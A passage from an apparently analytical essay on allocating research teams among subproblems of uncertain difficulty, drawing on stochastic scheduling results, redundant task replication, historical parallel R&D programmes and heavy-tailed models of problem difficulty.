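A small case shows how much this is worth. Each of three subproblems is equally likely to be of an easy kind, with an average of 1 year, or a hard kind, with an average of 5, and nobody can tell the kinds apart beforehand. There are two teams, and one has spent three years on the first subproblem without success. The chance that this subproblem is hard is now 92%, and its hazard has fallen from 0.6 to 0.27 a year. If the team stays while the other team starts on a new subproblem, the work takes another 7.54 years on average. If both teams turn to the new subproblems and come back to the old one later, it takes 7.66 years. Leaving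 costs six weeks, which isn't much, but the manager who expects a gain from leaving has the sign wrong. Somebody has to solve the resistant subproblem eventually, and postponing it makes a long final stretch with one team idle more likely. (This example mixes the same two exponential distributions for every job. Pinedo and Weiss (1979), in *Scheduling of stochastic tasks on two parallel processors*, had already proved LEPT optimal for mixtures of this kind on two machines.)

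The theorem requires one common distribution, but in the gamma model it still covers subproblems with different initial averages, as long as they share the same $a$. This is because a subproblem with $a = 2$ and $b = 6$ is mathematically identical to one with $a = 2$ and $b = 2$ that has already had 4 person-years of work without being solved.

It doesn't cover a pool with diminishing returns, but the dynamic programme gives a rough idea of what happens there. If long failure on the larger subproblem has raised its expected remaining work from 6 to 12 person-years, the best share for the smaller subproblem falls from 29% to 18%. If instead the smaller one has resisted until its expected remaining work matches the larger one's original 6 person-years, each should get half of the pool. In both cases, effort moves towards the subproblem that has resisted solution. These figures are approximate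 because they treat the new hazard as known and constant, which ignores what researchers will learn from further failure.

Failure on one subproblem can also be evidence about others. In *Some Results on a Bayesian Sequential Scheduling on Two Identical Parallel Processors*, one class of jobs has a known success rate and the other class shares an unknown one, so the scheduler learns about every job in the second class by working on any of them. The goal there is to minimise the sum of the completion times. When the goal is to minimise the last completion time, a single unknown factor that multiplies every difficulty gives no reason to move people, just as it gave no reason to change a fixed split. Failure on any subproblem raises all the difficulty estimates in the same proportion, so the 29%/71% split remains the best.

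### When past work brings the solution closer

Work on a subproblem can accumulate when it consists of several steps, each of which stays done once completed. If there are two successive steps, each requiring an exponentially distributed amount of work with a mean of 3 person-years, and outsiders can't see when the first is complete, the hazard rate for solving the subproblem starts at zero. It rises to 0.17 per person-year after 3 person-years of work and 0.27 after 12, and approaches 1/3.

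Weber's theorem also holds for rising hazards, but the subproblem with the lowest hazard is now the one that has had the least work. Teams should therefore work on neglected subproblems and leave the nearly finished one for later. The rule is still to work on the subproblem with the longest expected remaining time, but past work now shortens that time.

Completely predictable work is the extreme case. Suppose that each of three subproblems takes exactly 6 team-years, and that one has already received 4. If two teams start on the two untouched subproblems, all three have 2 team-years left after four years. The teams then rotate among them and finish all three after seven years in total. If one team instead starts by completing the subproblem that is nearly done, the project takes eight years.

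When several subproblems have had equal amounts of work, Weber lets them share the teams continuously. With three subproblems and two teams, each subproblem gets two thirds of a team's time until one is solved. Schedulers of computing jobs can approximate this by switching often, but researchers who switched subjects every month would probably lose more than they gained. With falling hazards, teams stay where they are, so they avoid this problem.

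If the logarithm of the probability density is concave or convex, both versions of the rule minimise the chance of finishing after any given date, as well as the average finishing time. The gamma model meets this condition, as do the uniform and Weibull distributions and others that Weber lists. Under the same condition, the rule remains the best one if the number of teams changes over time and new jobs arrive at random. Both extensions would matter to a growing research field that is still identifying its subproblems.

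### Telling the two cases apart

Whether a resistant subproblem should keep its team depends on whether its hazard is rising or falling, so researchers need evidence about which is happening. The most direct evidence is a record of comparable subproblems, including unsolved ones. Researchers can plot the logarithm of the fraction still unsolved against the work spent on them. A straight line means the hazard is constant, a curve that flattens means it is falling, and a curve that steepens means it is rising. Leaving out the unsolved subproblems would remove the cases that resisted longest and make the hazard after long failure look too high.

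*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) reports a test of roughly this kind. It examines how many times in a row people or organisations fail before they succeed, for example when submitting grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. If success were pure chance, the lengths of these streaks would follow an exponential distribution. If people learned from each failure, success would become more likely with every attempt, and very long streaks would be rarer than under pure chance. In all three domains, the distribution of streak lengths had a fat tail, with more long streaks than pure chance would produce, although performance improved from one attempt to the next.

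A fat tail points to a falling hazard, at least for an observer who can't tell in advance which cases are hard. This evidence is only suggestive for research subproblems, since the data count attempts rather than person-years, and a grant proposal can fail because its competitors were better. Still, the finding implies that visible improvement alone isn't enough to conclude that the hazard is rising.

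Researchers' yearly estimates of how much work remains on their subproblem may be more informative. If each year of work reduces the estimate by about a year, the work is accumulating. If the estimate stays the same, the hazard is roughly constant. In the gamma model with $a = 2$, the expected remaining work *grows* by a person-year for each person-year of failure. Researchers are biased judges of their own progress, so it would be worth checking their early estimates against what happened later. Intermediate results that other people can verify and build on are better evidence, provided that the solution needs them.

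Both effects can operate on the same subproblem. Take two successive steps with the same unknown success rate, and a gamma distribution with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, which gives an average of 6 person-years in total. The hazard after $t$ person-years is

$$h(t) = \frac{2t}{(3+t)(1+t)}.$$

The hazard is 0.19 after half a person-year, peaks at 0.27 after 1.7, and is back at 0.19 after 6. At first, the subproblem is most likely unsolved because the work isn't finished yet, and later because the subproblem is hard. This pattern seems plausible for research, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Weber says that the lowest-hazard rule is generally not optimal when the hazard rises and then falls.

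### Equal averages and hidden long tasks

LEPT doesn't determine an order when all the expected times are equal. Pinedo and Weiss (1987) studied jobs with the same mean but different variances in *The “Largest Variance First” Policy in Some Stochastic Scheduling Problems*. They showed that starting with the most variable jobs minimises the expected finishing time "for some very simple job length distributions". It also minimises the expected sum of the completion times.

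Suppose that two teams have three subproblems, and each team must finish one before starting another. Two subproblems take exactly 2 years each, and the third takes either 1 or 3 years with equal probability. If the uncertain one starts first, the teams finish after 3 or 4 years, an average of 3.5. If it starts last, they finish after 3 or 5 years, an average of 4. Starting it first is faster on average because whichever team is free first can take the remaining subproblem, whereas a team working on the uncertain one last leaves the other with nothing to do.

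Borst, Bruno and colleagues looked for the best policy in what they consider probably the simplest case without a monotone hazard, in *Scheduling Two-Point Stochastic Jobs to Minimize the Makespan on Two Parallel Machines*. Every job takes either one unit of time or some fixed larger number of units. A job unfinished after its first unit must be a long one, so its hazard is zero until the final unit, when completion is certain.

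Suppose that each subproblem takes 1 year with probability 40% and 5 years otherwise. Two teams have three subproblems left. One has turned out to be long and needs 4 more years of work, and the other two are untouched and take 3.4 years on average. The long one has both the longest expected remaining time and the lowest hazard, so under either rule a team would work on it immediately. We calculate that this gives an expected finishing time of 5.80 years, compared with 5.72 if the teams start with the two untouched subproblems.

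Starting with the untouched subproblems can help because a year's work on one shows whether it is short or long. Finding a long one early is useful because, if the teams start it late, it will still be unfinished after the others are solved. But if both untouched subproblems are short, the year spent on them only delays the known long one. In this example, the benefit and the delay balance when the chance that an untouched subproblem is short is 50%. Above that, the teams should start on the known long one at once.

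Borst and colleagues prove that the best policy has this form in general. While enough untouched jobs remain, both machines should work on those. The choice is difficult only when few untouched jobs are left and exactly one job is known to be long. Whether to give the long job a machine at that point, which they call "panicking", depends on whether the chance of a short job exceeds a threshold. Two-point jobs on two machines therefore have an explicit solution, but it isn't a simple ranking by hazard or by expected time. They know of no simple optimal policy for general distributions, and they found even modest extensions of their own case much harder to analyse.

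Research managers can still learn from the two-point case that a short, inexpensive trial of each untouched subproblem may be worth more than another year on one already known to be long. How much more depends on how well a trial distinguishes easy subproblems from hard ones, and in this model it does so perfectly.

### Researchers with different skills

So far we have assumed that every team is equally good at everything. If some teams are faster than others by the same factor on every subproblem, the theory needs only a small change. Weber credits Weiss and Pinedo with this model, in which the fastest machine should take the job with the lowest success rate, the second fastest the job with the next lowest, and so on. In the running example, suppose one team works at 1.5 times the standard speed and the other at half speed, and the faster team takes over whatever remains after the first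 success. The expected finishing time is 4.67 years if the faster team starts on the larger subproblem and 4.93 years if it starts on the smaller one.

Skills are usually more specific than that. *Approximation Algorithms for Multiprocessor Scheduling under Uncertainty* (Lin and Rajaraman, 2007) models workers whose chance of completing a task in a given period depends on both the worker and the task. Several workers can attempt the same task at once, and their attempts succeed or fail independently. One intended application is project management, where a manager estimates these chances from experience and wants the project to finish as early as possible on average. The other is grid computing, which spreads a large calculation over many distant machines.

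Consider two researchers, X and Y, and two subproblems, A and B. In a year of work, X has a 50% chance of solving A or a 40% chance of solving B, while Y's chances are 40% and 10%. If they work separately until one subproblem is solved and then work together on the other, the expected time to solve both is 3.73 years when X starts on A and Y on B, but 2.91 years when they swap. X should therefore start on B, despite having a better chance of solving A, because Y is nearly as good as X at A but much worse at B.

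A two-by-two case takes a few lines of arithmetic, but large cases are hard to solve. Lin and Rajaraman cite Malewicz, who introduced the problem and showed that an exact solution is practical if both the number of workers and the number of tasks that can run in parallel are small and fixed. If either can grow, the problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no efficient method can guarantee an expected finishing time within 25% of the best in every case.

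In each period, their own method for independent tasks looks for an assignment with a high sum of chances of success over the unfinished tasks. Its expected finishing time is at most the best possible one multiplied by a factor proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of tasks. This bounds the worst case as lists get longer, but it is a weak guarantee for any particular list. In the example above, maximising the sum would put both researchers on A, because $0.5 + 0.4$ is the largest available. The expected finishing time would then be 3.60 years, 24% longer than the best.

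Lin and Rajaraman also consider schedules that fix every assignment in advance, regardless of which tasks are already complete. These schedules are easier to write down and analyse, but their guarantee is weaker, with a factor that can grow like $\log^2 n$ in Lin and Rajaraman's first version. The weaker guarantee doesn't measure how much time a fixed schedule loses in practice, but it is consistent with the running example, where reallocation saves more than a year.

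With perhaps a dozen subproblems and a few groups of researchers, the obstacle is likely to be a lack of data rather than computing power. Someone would have to estimate every group's probability of success on every subproblem, and nobody has good data on those probabilities.

### Adaptive plans for project networks

The problem is harder for project planners because some tasks can't start until others are complete. *Planning and Dynamic Control of Projects under Uncertainty* studies how to move resources during a project as the actual task times become known. It found dynamic programming computationally intractable even for very small problems, so it compared rules of thumb by simulation instead.

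Tereso, Araújo and Elmaghraby (2001), in *Adaptive Resource Allocation in Multimodal Activity Networks*, come closest to the effort model. They argue that much of the uncertainty about a task lies in its work content, and that planners have wrongly attributed it to the task's duration. A manager who says a job will take four days has already assumed how many hours a day somebody will spend on it. The paper's model therefore makes the work content random, with linear returns to resources within fixed limits.

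Their method works backwards from the end of the project, as in the running example, but the state is the set of dates at which certain stages were reached. It produces a policy that sets the resources for a later task according to how the earlier ones turned out. The policy is only partly adaptive, because the planner sets each task's allocation once, without revising it while the task is running, and fixes some allocations at the outset to keep the calculation manageable.

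The example network has eleven tasks. The allocations to four of them, along the path with the most tasks, adapt to events, and the allocations to the other seven are chosen in advance. With five possible levels for each of the seven, there are 78,125 combinations, even though the example simplifies each exponential distribution to four values. An initial guess gave an expected cost of 348. A search lowered this to 281, and small adjustments then lowered it to 275. The main text states at one point that the search covered every combination, but a footnote states that it didn't. The footnote must be right, because the adjustments used the same five levels and still found a lower cost.

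All these figures are costs, not dates. Tereso and colleagues add the cost of resources to a penalty for each week of lateness, and they assume that the resource is abundant, so giving more to one task takes nothing from another. The research pool in the running example is fixed in size and already paid for, so their method could be adapted to it, but their allocations can't be used unchanged. For exponential work content, Elmaghraby and Ramachandra proved that their similar cost function is convex. They found its optimum in a finite number of steps with a procedure resembling policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and then improves it.

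When effort costs money, the case for working on several subproblems at once can weaken. Biagi and Denicolò (2014), in *Timing of Discovery and the Division of Profit With Complementary Innovations*, study complementary innovations that firms can achieve independently. They identify circumstances in which the firms should pursue these innovations one after another, in an order set beforehand, probably because a firm that waits can delay its spending until the other pieces are in place. A planner who cares only about the finishing date gains nothing from this delay, but specialised firms still have a reason to wait. Biagi and Denicolò describe the result as a war of attrition in which each firm would like the others to succeed first.

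## Running several attempts at the same insight

Extra researchers don't have to join the team that is already working on a subproblem. They can start a second attempt of their own, and then only the first attempt to succeed counts. If attempt $j$ at subproblem $i$ takes $T_{ij}$ years, subproblem $i$ takes $\min_j T_{ij}$, and the finishing time is

$$M = \max_i\,\min_j\,T_{ij}.$$

Computer scientists have studied this formula because data centres often send the same task to several machines and use whichever result arrives first. Economists had earlier studied a similar question about weapons that the US military was developing through several approaches at once.

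### What another attempt saves

Let $S(t)$ be the probability that one attempt takes longer than $t$ years. If $k$ attempts are independent and start together, the probability that all of them take longer than $t$ is $S(t)^k$. How much time the extra attempts save depends on the distribution of completion times for a single attempt.

For exponential times with mean $m$, $S(t)^k = e^{-kt/m}$. This is the survival function of an exponential distribution with mean $m/k$, so $k$ attempts are $k$ times as fast on average. If every attempt takes exactly $m$ years, they all finish on the same day and the extra ones save no time.

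A Pareto distribution with a minimum of $a$ years and tail constant $\alpha$ has $S(t)^k = (a/t)^{k\alpha}$. That is a Pareto distribution with the same minimum and a thinner tail, and its mean is

$$a\,\frac{k\alpha}{k\alpha - 1}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, one attempt takes 3 years on average. The table compares the three cases, all with this average.

| Attempts | Exponential (years) | Fixed (years) | Pareto (years) | Pareto, total team-years |
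|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 1.20 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 3.00 | 1.09 | 8.7 |

In the Pareto case, the second attempt halves the average time, which matches linear returns to effort. Going from four attempts to eight cuts the average by only 9%, because no attempt can take less than a year. In the speed-up function, $p$ has fallen from 1 to about 0.14.

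Extra attempts shorten the time to solve the last subproblem more than the average time to solve a single one, because they mostly remove the very long cases. If five subproblems all have this Pareto distribution, the last is solved after 8.01 years on average with one attempt at each, and after 2.37 years with two. The second attempt only halves the average time for a single subproblem.

The total labour can also fall. Raaijmakers and Borst (2020), in *Achievable Stability in Redundancy Systems*, use a standard result about $k$ times the average time taken by the fastest of $k$ copies. This total rises with $k$ if a job that has been running for a while tends to have less time left than a fresh one, and falls if it tends to have more. The total stays the same for the exponential distribution, which is the boundary between the two cases.

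### Luck and difficulty

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, and for research that is a strong assumption. Two teams may both take long because both were unlucky, or because the subproblem is hard. To separate the two, write the time of attempt $j$ as $T_j = X\,Y_j$, where $X$ is the difficulty that all attempts share and $Y_j$ is the luck of one attempt. If difficulty and luck are independent, the average time for $k$ attempts is

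$$E[X]\;E[\min(Y_1,\dots,Y_k)].$$

More attempts reduce the second factor and leave the first one alone.

*Approximations to Study the Impact of the Service Discipline in Systems* (2024) distinguishes models of copied computing jobs in which the copies are independent, models in which they are identical, and an intermediate model that combines a fixed job size with a random slowdown of each machine. When the copies are identical, copying only uses up capacity. *Stability of Redundancy Systems with Processor Sharing* (2019) notes that the largest load such a system can sustain is inversely proportional to the number of copies. Raaijmakers and Borst conclude that the best number of copies depends on how much a given job's speed varies between machines, not on how much the jobs vary in size.

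A wide spread of possible completion times isn't by itself a reason to add teams. Suppose subproblems A and B each take 1 or 7 years with equal probability. A's time depends on luck, so every new attempt is a new draw, while B's depends on its difficulty, so every attempt takes equally long. With one team on each, the expected finishing time is 5.5 years. A third team making a second attempt at A lowers this to 4.75 years, but a second attempt at B changes nothing. Yet with one team each, A and B have the same average time, spread and chance of finishing last. The share-of-finishing-time rule for fixed splits also treats them alike, because it rests on the assumption that effort speeds up both.

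Splitting a fixed pool of people into separate teams can help or hurt, depending on why finishing times vary. In the running example with exponential times, the best fixed split gave an expected finishing time of 8.39 years. Suppose each of the two groups now divides into four equal teams that attempt its subproblem separately. Under square-root returns, each team works at half the group's speed. If the variation is luck that differs from team to team, four half-speed attempts succeed at twice the rate of one full-speed attempt, and the expected time drops to 4.19 years. If the variation comes from difficulty that all four teams share, every attempt takes twice as long, and the expected time rises to 16.8 years.

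If completion times were purely exponential, it would be best to split into single researchers, which is hard to take literally. With a minimum duration, splitting helps only up to a point. For the Pareto subproblem above, one large team takes 3 years on average, two half-sized teams take 2.12, three smaller teams take 2.23 and four take 2.40.

Not knowing which team suits a subproblem can make duplicate attempts worthwhile, just as luck in how long the work takes can. Raaijmakers and Borst find that when nobody can see in advance which machine suits which job, running copies of a job on several machines may help even if the speeds hardly vary once the type of job is known. Suppose one of two teams would solve a subproblem in 1 year and the other in 9, and the manager can't tell which is which. Picking one at random takes 5 years on average, while setting both to work takes 1 year and uses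 only 2 team-years. If the manager knew which team was faster, the slower team's year of work would be wasted.

Luck also tends to average out over long tasks. *Delay-optimal policies in partial fork-join systems with redundancy and random slowdowns* (2019) models slowdowns that vary less for larger jobs and finds that larger jobs should never get more copies than smaller ones. The same thing happens with a subproblem that takes one team 6 years on average. If it is a single step whose length is exponentially distributed, the first of two independent attempts finishes in 3 years on average. If it is two successive exponential steps averaging 3 years each, the first attempt finishes in 3.75 years on average, because a team that was quick on the first step may be slow on the second. If the teams share results, both can start the second step as soon as either finishes the first, which brings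 the average back to 3 years. But sharing may also lead both teams to make the same mistakes, which would make their luck less independent.

### Copying only the last unfinished tasks

Researchers can decide whether to start another attempt after seeing how the first is going. Wang, Joshi and Wornell (2014), in *Efficient Task Replication for Fast Response Times in Parallel Computation*, give an example of a task that takes 2 seconds with probability 0.9 and 7 seconds with probability 0.1. One machine takes 2.5 seconds on average. Two machines started together take 2.05 seconds on average but use 4.1 seconds of machine time. If the second machine starts only when the first is still running after 2 seconds, the average is 2.23 seconds and the machine time is 2.46, both lower than with one machine. This works because a task still running after 2 seconds has 5 more to go, and a fresh copy will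 probably finish sooner.

When several tasks must all finish, choosing the copies for each task separately can be worse than choosing them together, because a copy of one task can't make the whole set finish sooner if another task is certain to take longer.

Wang, Joshi and Wornell (2015), in *Efficient Straggler Replication in Large-scale Parallel Computing*, therefore copy only the stragglers. Their job consists of $n$ similar tasks that start at once on different machines. When all but a fraction $f$ have finished, the scheduler launches $r$ new copies of each remaining task. It either keeps the original running or kills it and launches one more copy in its place. For a large number of tasks, with $F(t)$ as the probability that a task takes at most $t$, the expected finishing time is

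$$E[M] = F^{-1}(1-f) + E[\max(R_1,\dots,R_{fn})].$$

The first term is the wait until copying starts. In the second term, $R_i$ is the time that the fastest copy of straggler $i$ still needs. Cost is the total machine time per task. Copying earlier shortens the first term but leaves more stragglers to wait for.

What this buys depends on the tail. Take 400 tasks that each need at least 1 unit of time plus an exponential amount averaging 1. Without copying, the job takes 7.57 units. We calculate that one extra copy of each of the last 40 tasks lowers this to 5.94 and raises machine time per task by 3%, from 2 to 2.06. (The cost formula that Wang and colleagues print gives a higher figure, but it contains an extra term that doesn't vanish when there are no copies, which must be a mistake.)

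With a Pareto tail the gain is much larger. For 400 tasks with a minimum of 2 units and $\alpha = 2$, Wang and colleagues report that copying cuts the finishing time from 70 units to about 15 while also reducing machine time. We calculate from their formulas that replacing each of the last 14 tasks with two fresh copies is enough to cut the finishing time to 15.4 units and machine time per task from 4 to 3.8. Wang and colleagues also show that with $r$ extra copies the finishing time grows with the number of tasks $n$ in proportion to $n^{1/(\alpha(r+1))}$, compared with $n^{1/\alpha}$ without copies, so the first extra copy slows this growth the most.

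They tried this on recorded task times from Google's data centres:

| Job | No copies (seconds) | With copies, at no higher cost (seconds) | Fraction copied | Extra copies of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,026 tasks | 5,068 | 1,676 | 34% | 4 |
| 488 tasks | 1,418 | 463 | 3.8% | 4 |
| The same 488 without the three slowest | 520 | 432 | 4.4% | 4 |

The second and third rows differ by three tasks, so most of the time that copying saved on the 488-task job had been spent waiting for those three.

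These results come from simulation, which draws each new copy's completion time from the record of the whole job. This assumes that a task is slow because it landed on a bad machine. If the three slow tasks contained more work, their copies would have been just as slow and most of the saving would not have occurred. The assumption is plausible for machines that run near-identical tasks, but whether it holds for research subproblems is in dispute.

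Whether to keep the original depends on how its remaining time compares with the time a fresh copy would take. In the example with a minimum of 1 unit, keeping it is better, because a new copy has to get through the minimum again. Keeping the original was also better for the Google jobs. *Optimal Server Selection for Straggler Mitigation* (2019) allows several rounds of copying and finds that more rounds give a better trade-off between time and cost.

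A research field could do something similar without hiring anybody. In the earlier example, five teams work on five subproblems with exponential times averaging 2 years, and the last solution arrives after 4.57 years on average if no team switches subproblems. If every team that succeeds starts a new attempt at an unsolved subproblem, all five teams stay useful to the end, so a solution arrives every 0.4 years on average and the project takes an average of 2 years. As before, this assumes that the variation in times is pure luck. If the variation comes entirely from difficulty shared by all attempts at a subproblem, the new attempts start late and never overtake the original ones, so the project still takes 4.57 years on average.

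### Parallel development paths

Around 1960, economists at the RAND Corporation asked whether the US Air Force was wasting money by paying for competing designs. Nelson (1959) argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that developing several designs in parallel makes most sense when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

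*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells the fighter-aircraft example that Nelson published in 1961. Each prototype costs \$10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 it is a good design, which takes another \$50 million and 20 months to develop. Otherwise, development takes another \$100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes at the same time and then develops only one, choosing a good design if there is one.

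| Plan | Expected cost (\$ million) | Expected time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 |

Two prototypes are both cheaper and faster than one. If a month's delay costs \$1 million, three are best. Scherer objected that Nelson had left out the serial plan in the last row, in which the Air Force drops a bad design and tries another. Including it restores the trade-off between cost and speed, because it is the cheapest of the four plans and also the slowest. It is therefore the worst plan for someone who cares only about the completion date.

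Nelson's aircraft was a single problem. If the aircraft also needs a new engine that is certain to take 55 months, the second prototype brings the expected finish forward from 64 to 60.4 months. That saving of 3.6 months is half of what the second prototype saves on the airframe alone, because a good design now has to wait for the engine.

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, considered problems with many possible approaches, each with a low chance of success, such as Edison's search for a lamp filament. Suppose there are 60 approaches that each take one period and have a 5% chance of working. Running them all at once takes one period. Running ten per period takes an average of 2.4 periods but only 24 approaches, because the search stops at the first success. The six-period schedule that needs the fewest approaches on average tries 6, 7, 8, 10,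 12 and then 17. It needs only 3.3% fewer than running ten per period, and by our calculation it raises the average time to 2.9 periods. A field that wants the earliest date should instead try as many approaches as it can early on.

Scherer found, however, that the case for working in series gets stronger if a failed trial helps people choose better ones. If teams working at the same time help each other, that favors working in parallel.

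Scherer's best-known historical case involves the material for an atomic bomb, an input the project couldn't do without. In 1942 the US government was backing five methods of producing it, each expected to cost about \$100 million, and it carried four of them into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but the government cancelled the plant less than a year later because the method had proved intractable. A programme that had backed only the favourite could have lost a lot of time. Scherer also warned that an organisation running several trials may prefer certain broad approaches, which makes the trials succeed or fail together, so five teams with the same background may be worth much less than five independent attempts.

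### A bad approach or a hard problem

A team that has failed for two years has to decide whether to change its approach. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Nicholas Wu models this choice with uncertainty about both the approaches and the problem's difficulty. Each approach is valid or flawed, independently of the others, and a flawed one never works. The problem is easy or hard, and a valid approach succeeds at a higher rate when the problem is easy. The researcher values earlier success more, has one unit of effort to divide among the approaches found so far, and can find a new one at a fixed cost.

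If the difficulty is known, the researcher's best plan is to put a fixed amount of effort into one approach, then drop it for good and start another. This effort limit is higher when starting a new approach takes more effort, and lower when valid approaches succeed faster.

When the difficulty is unknown, the researcher should sometimes return to an earlier approach. After some effort on the first approach, the researcher starts a second and gives it the same amount. If neither has succeeded, the researcher splits effort evenly between the two for a while before starting a third. Each time, every existing approach must receive more total effort before the next one starts. In one of Wu's examples, three quarters of approaches are valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy (a success rate of 2 per unit of time) or hard (a rate of 1). The first approach gets all the effort until time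 1.06, the second gets it until 2.12, and the two share it equally until 2.25, when the third starts.

When the researcher leaves the first approach, the chance that it is valid has fallen from 75% to 41%. Failure on the second approach then makes it more likely that the problem is hard, which would partly explain why the first one failed, so the first approach's chance of being valid rises to 43%. Its expected success rate stays almost the same, at 0.52, because a hard problem also slows down valid approaches. The researcher goes back to it because the expected rate for a brand-new approach falls from 1.05 to 0.98, which is still higher than the first approach's rate but no longer high enough to justify the effort of finding a new approach straight away.

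The researcher in Wu's model has one problem and discounts the future, so the exact switching times don't carry over to a list of subproblems, but the even split probably does. For a given set of approaches and a given total effort, spreading the effort evenly gives the highest chance of having succeeded by that point, whether the problem is easy or hard, so anyone who wants to finish earlier would choose it. Wu also says that the main conclusions hold if the researcher has to spend time getting up to speed on each new approach, which seems closer to a research team's situation.

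The model also qualifies the earlier result that teams should stay with a subproblem they haven't yet solved if failure lowers its hazard. A team can stay with the subproblem and still drop its approach. If approaches differ in promise, Wu suggests starting with those most likely to be valid. The untried approaches then look less and less promising, which is a reason to return to old ones even when the difficulty is known.

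If "hard" means impossible, the researcher starts only a limited number of approaches. With the same starting beliefs, the chance that the problem is impossible is 98% once three approaches have failed, each after so much work that a valid one would almost certainly have succeeded on an easy problem. Wu's researcher would eventually stop looking for new ideas, but a project that needs every subproblem solved can't finish without this one.

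## When the expected finishing time is infinite or is the wrong goal

If one required subproblem may be impossible, the project may never finish, and its expected finishing time is infinite however people divide their effort. The expected time is also infinite if every subproblem has a solution but the difficulty of one has a heavy enough tail. In either case, people can't use expected finishing time to choose between ways of dividing effort.

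### How a mean becomes infinite

Deep ignorance about how hard a problem is can be enough to make its expected difficulty infinite. In his Global Priorities Project article, Cotton-Barratt argued that people who have no idea of a problem's scale should start from a prior that favours no scale. After $z$ person-years of failure, the chance that the total difficulty exceeds $D$ is then $(z/D)^\alpha$, which is a Pareto distribution. He saw no obvious way to derive $\alpha$ from first principles and hoped to estimate it from a broad class of solved problems. His argument doesn't require $\alpha$ to be above 1, and the mean difficulty is infinite when $\alpha$ is 1 or less.

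If $\alpha = 1$ and 5 person-years of work have failed, another 5 person-years have an even chance of bringing the solution, and another 45 have a 90% chance. The expected difficulty is still infinite. If we cap the difficulty at 50 person-years, its mean is 16.5, and every tenfold increase in the cap adds another 11.5.

However effort is divided, a project that needs this subproblem also has an infinite expected finishing time, because it takes at least as long as the whole pool would need for this subproblem alone. Independent attempts can sometimes make the expected time finite, since two attempts with $\alpha = 0.8$ have a combined constant of 1.6. But this works only if the tail comes from luck, and here it comes from ignorance about the difficulty, which all the attempts share.

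In Cotton-Barratt's other model, where every doubling of resources between a lower limit $x$ and an upper limit $y$ is equally likely to contain the solution, the mean is

$$\frac{y - x}{\ln(y/x)}.$$

With $x = 1$ and $y = 1{,}000$ person-years, the mean is 145 and the median is 32. Increasing $y$ to a million raises the mean to about 72,000 and the median to 1,000. The mean therefore depends mostly on a guess about the worst case, and it grows without bound as $y$ does. With no upper limit, the model isn't a probability distribution, as Cotton-Barratt noted.

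He also pointed out that a Pareto distribution gives no chance that the problem is impossible, although some problems will turn out to be. Even a 1% chance of impossibility makes the mean finishing time infinite. But if nobody will give up and the effort has no other use, the split makes no difference when a subproblem is impossible, so planners can ignore those cases and minimise the expected finishing time assuming every subproblem is solvable. In the running example with exponential difficulties, a 30% chance that the larger subproblem is impossible leaves the smaller one's best share at 27%. Planners can't ignore the very long cases in a thick tail, because those cases do finish and the split affects when.

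### Goals that stay finite

One substitute is the median, the time by which the project has an even chance of being finished. In the running example, the best achievable median is 6.5 years, with 35% of the pool on the smaller subproblem. The median doesn't depend on how late the late cases are, so a thick tail alone doesn't make it infinite, but it is infinite if the project is more likely than not to be impossible. With a 30% chance that the larger subproblem is impossible, the best median is 10.2 years and the smaller subproblem's share falls to 29%.

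Another goal is discounted value, which values success at date $M$ at $e^{-rM}$ times its value today. Very late success is then worth almost as little as never succeeding. Economists have long valued research projects this way. *Optimal Management of a Research and Development Project* (Lucas, 1971) models a project that costs money until it is completed and then earns a return. Its models include some with a random completion date and some in which extra spending brings completion forward.

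The discount rate $r$ can also represent a constant chance per year of an event that would make the work useless. Then $e^{-rM}$ is the chance that the project finishes before the event. In the running example, the best share for the smaller subproblem is about 30% when $r$ is 5% a year, close to the 27% that minimises the expected finishing time. When $r$ is 50% a year, the best share is 40%.

The remaining alternative to minimizing the expected finishing time is to maximize the chance of finishing by a fixed date. This goal suits a project whose results are useful only before a known deadline, and it leads to a simple rule for dividing effort.

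### The rule for a fixed date

Suppose the difficulties are independent, and let $F_i(w)$ be the chance that subproblem $i$ takes at most $w$ person-years of work. By date $t$, a share $e_i$ has done $t e_i^{\,p}$ person-years, so

$$P(M \le t) = \prod_i F_i\big(t\,e_i^{\,p}\big).$$

The best split maximises this product. Raising a subproblem's effort by 1% does $p$ per cent more work on it. If $f_i$ is the probability density of its difficulty, 1% more work raises its own chance of success by

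$$s_i = \frac{w_i\,f_i(w_i)}{F_i(w_i)}$$

per cent. At the best split, moving a person from one subproblem to another no longer raises the product, which requires shares proportional to $s_i$.

When the date is close and a solution is unlikely, an exponentially distributed difficulty has $s_i$ near 1, because the chance is roughly the hazard rate times the work done. The product is then roughly

$$\prod_i h_i\,t\,e_i^{\,p},$$

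where $h_i$ is the initial hazard rate. The hazard rates only multiply the whole expression by a constant. Equal shares are therefore best, however hard each subproblem is.

The table gives the results for the running example with exponential work content and a fixed split.

| Date (years) | Smaller subproblem's best share | Chance at that share | Chance at an even split | Chance at 10% on the smaller |
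|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 37% | 37.8% | 36.9% | 29.9% |
| 10 | 30% | 70.3% | 67.2% | 63.1% |
| 20 | 22% | 93.9% | 90.5% | 91.7% |

At 100 years the best share falls to 12%, and it approaches 10% as the date moves further out. For distant dates, both subproblems will almost certainly be finished, and the remaining risk comes mainly from the one with the lower success rate. Equalising the two rates requires a 10% and 90% split, the same as the power rule gives for known difficulties.

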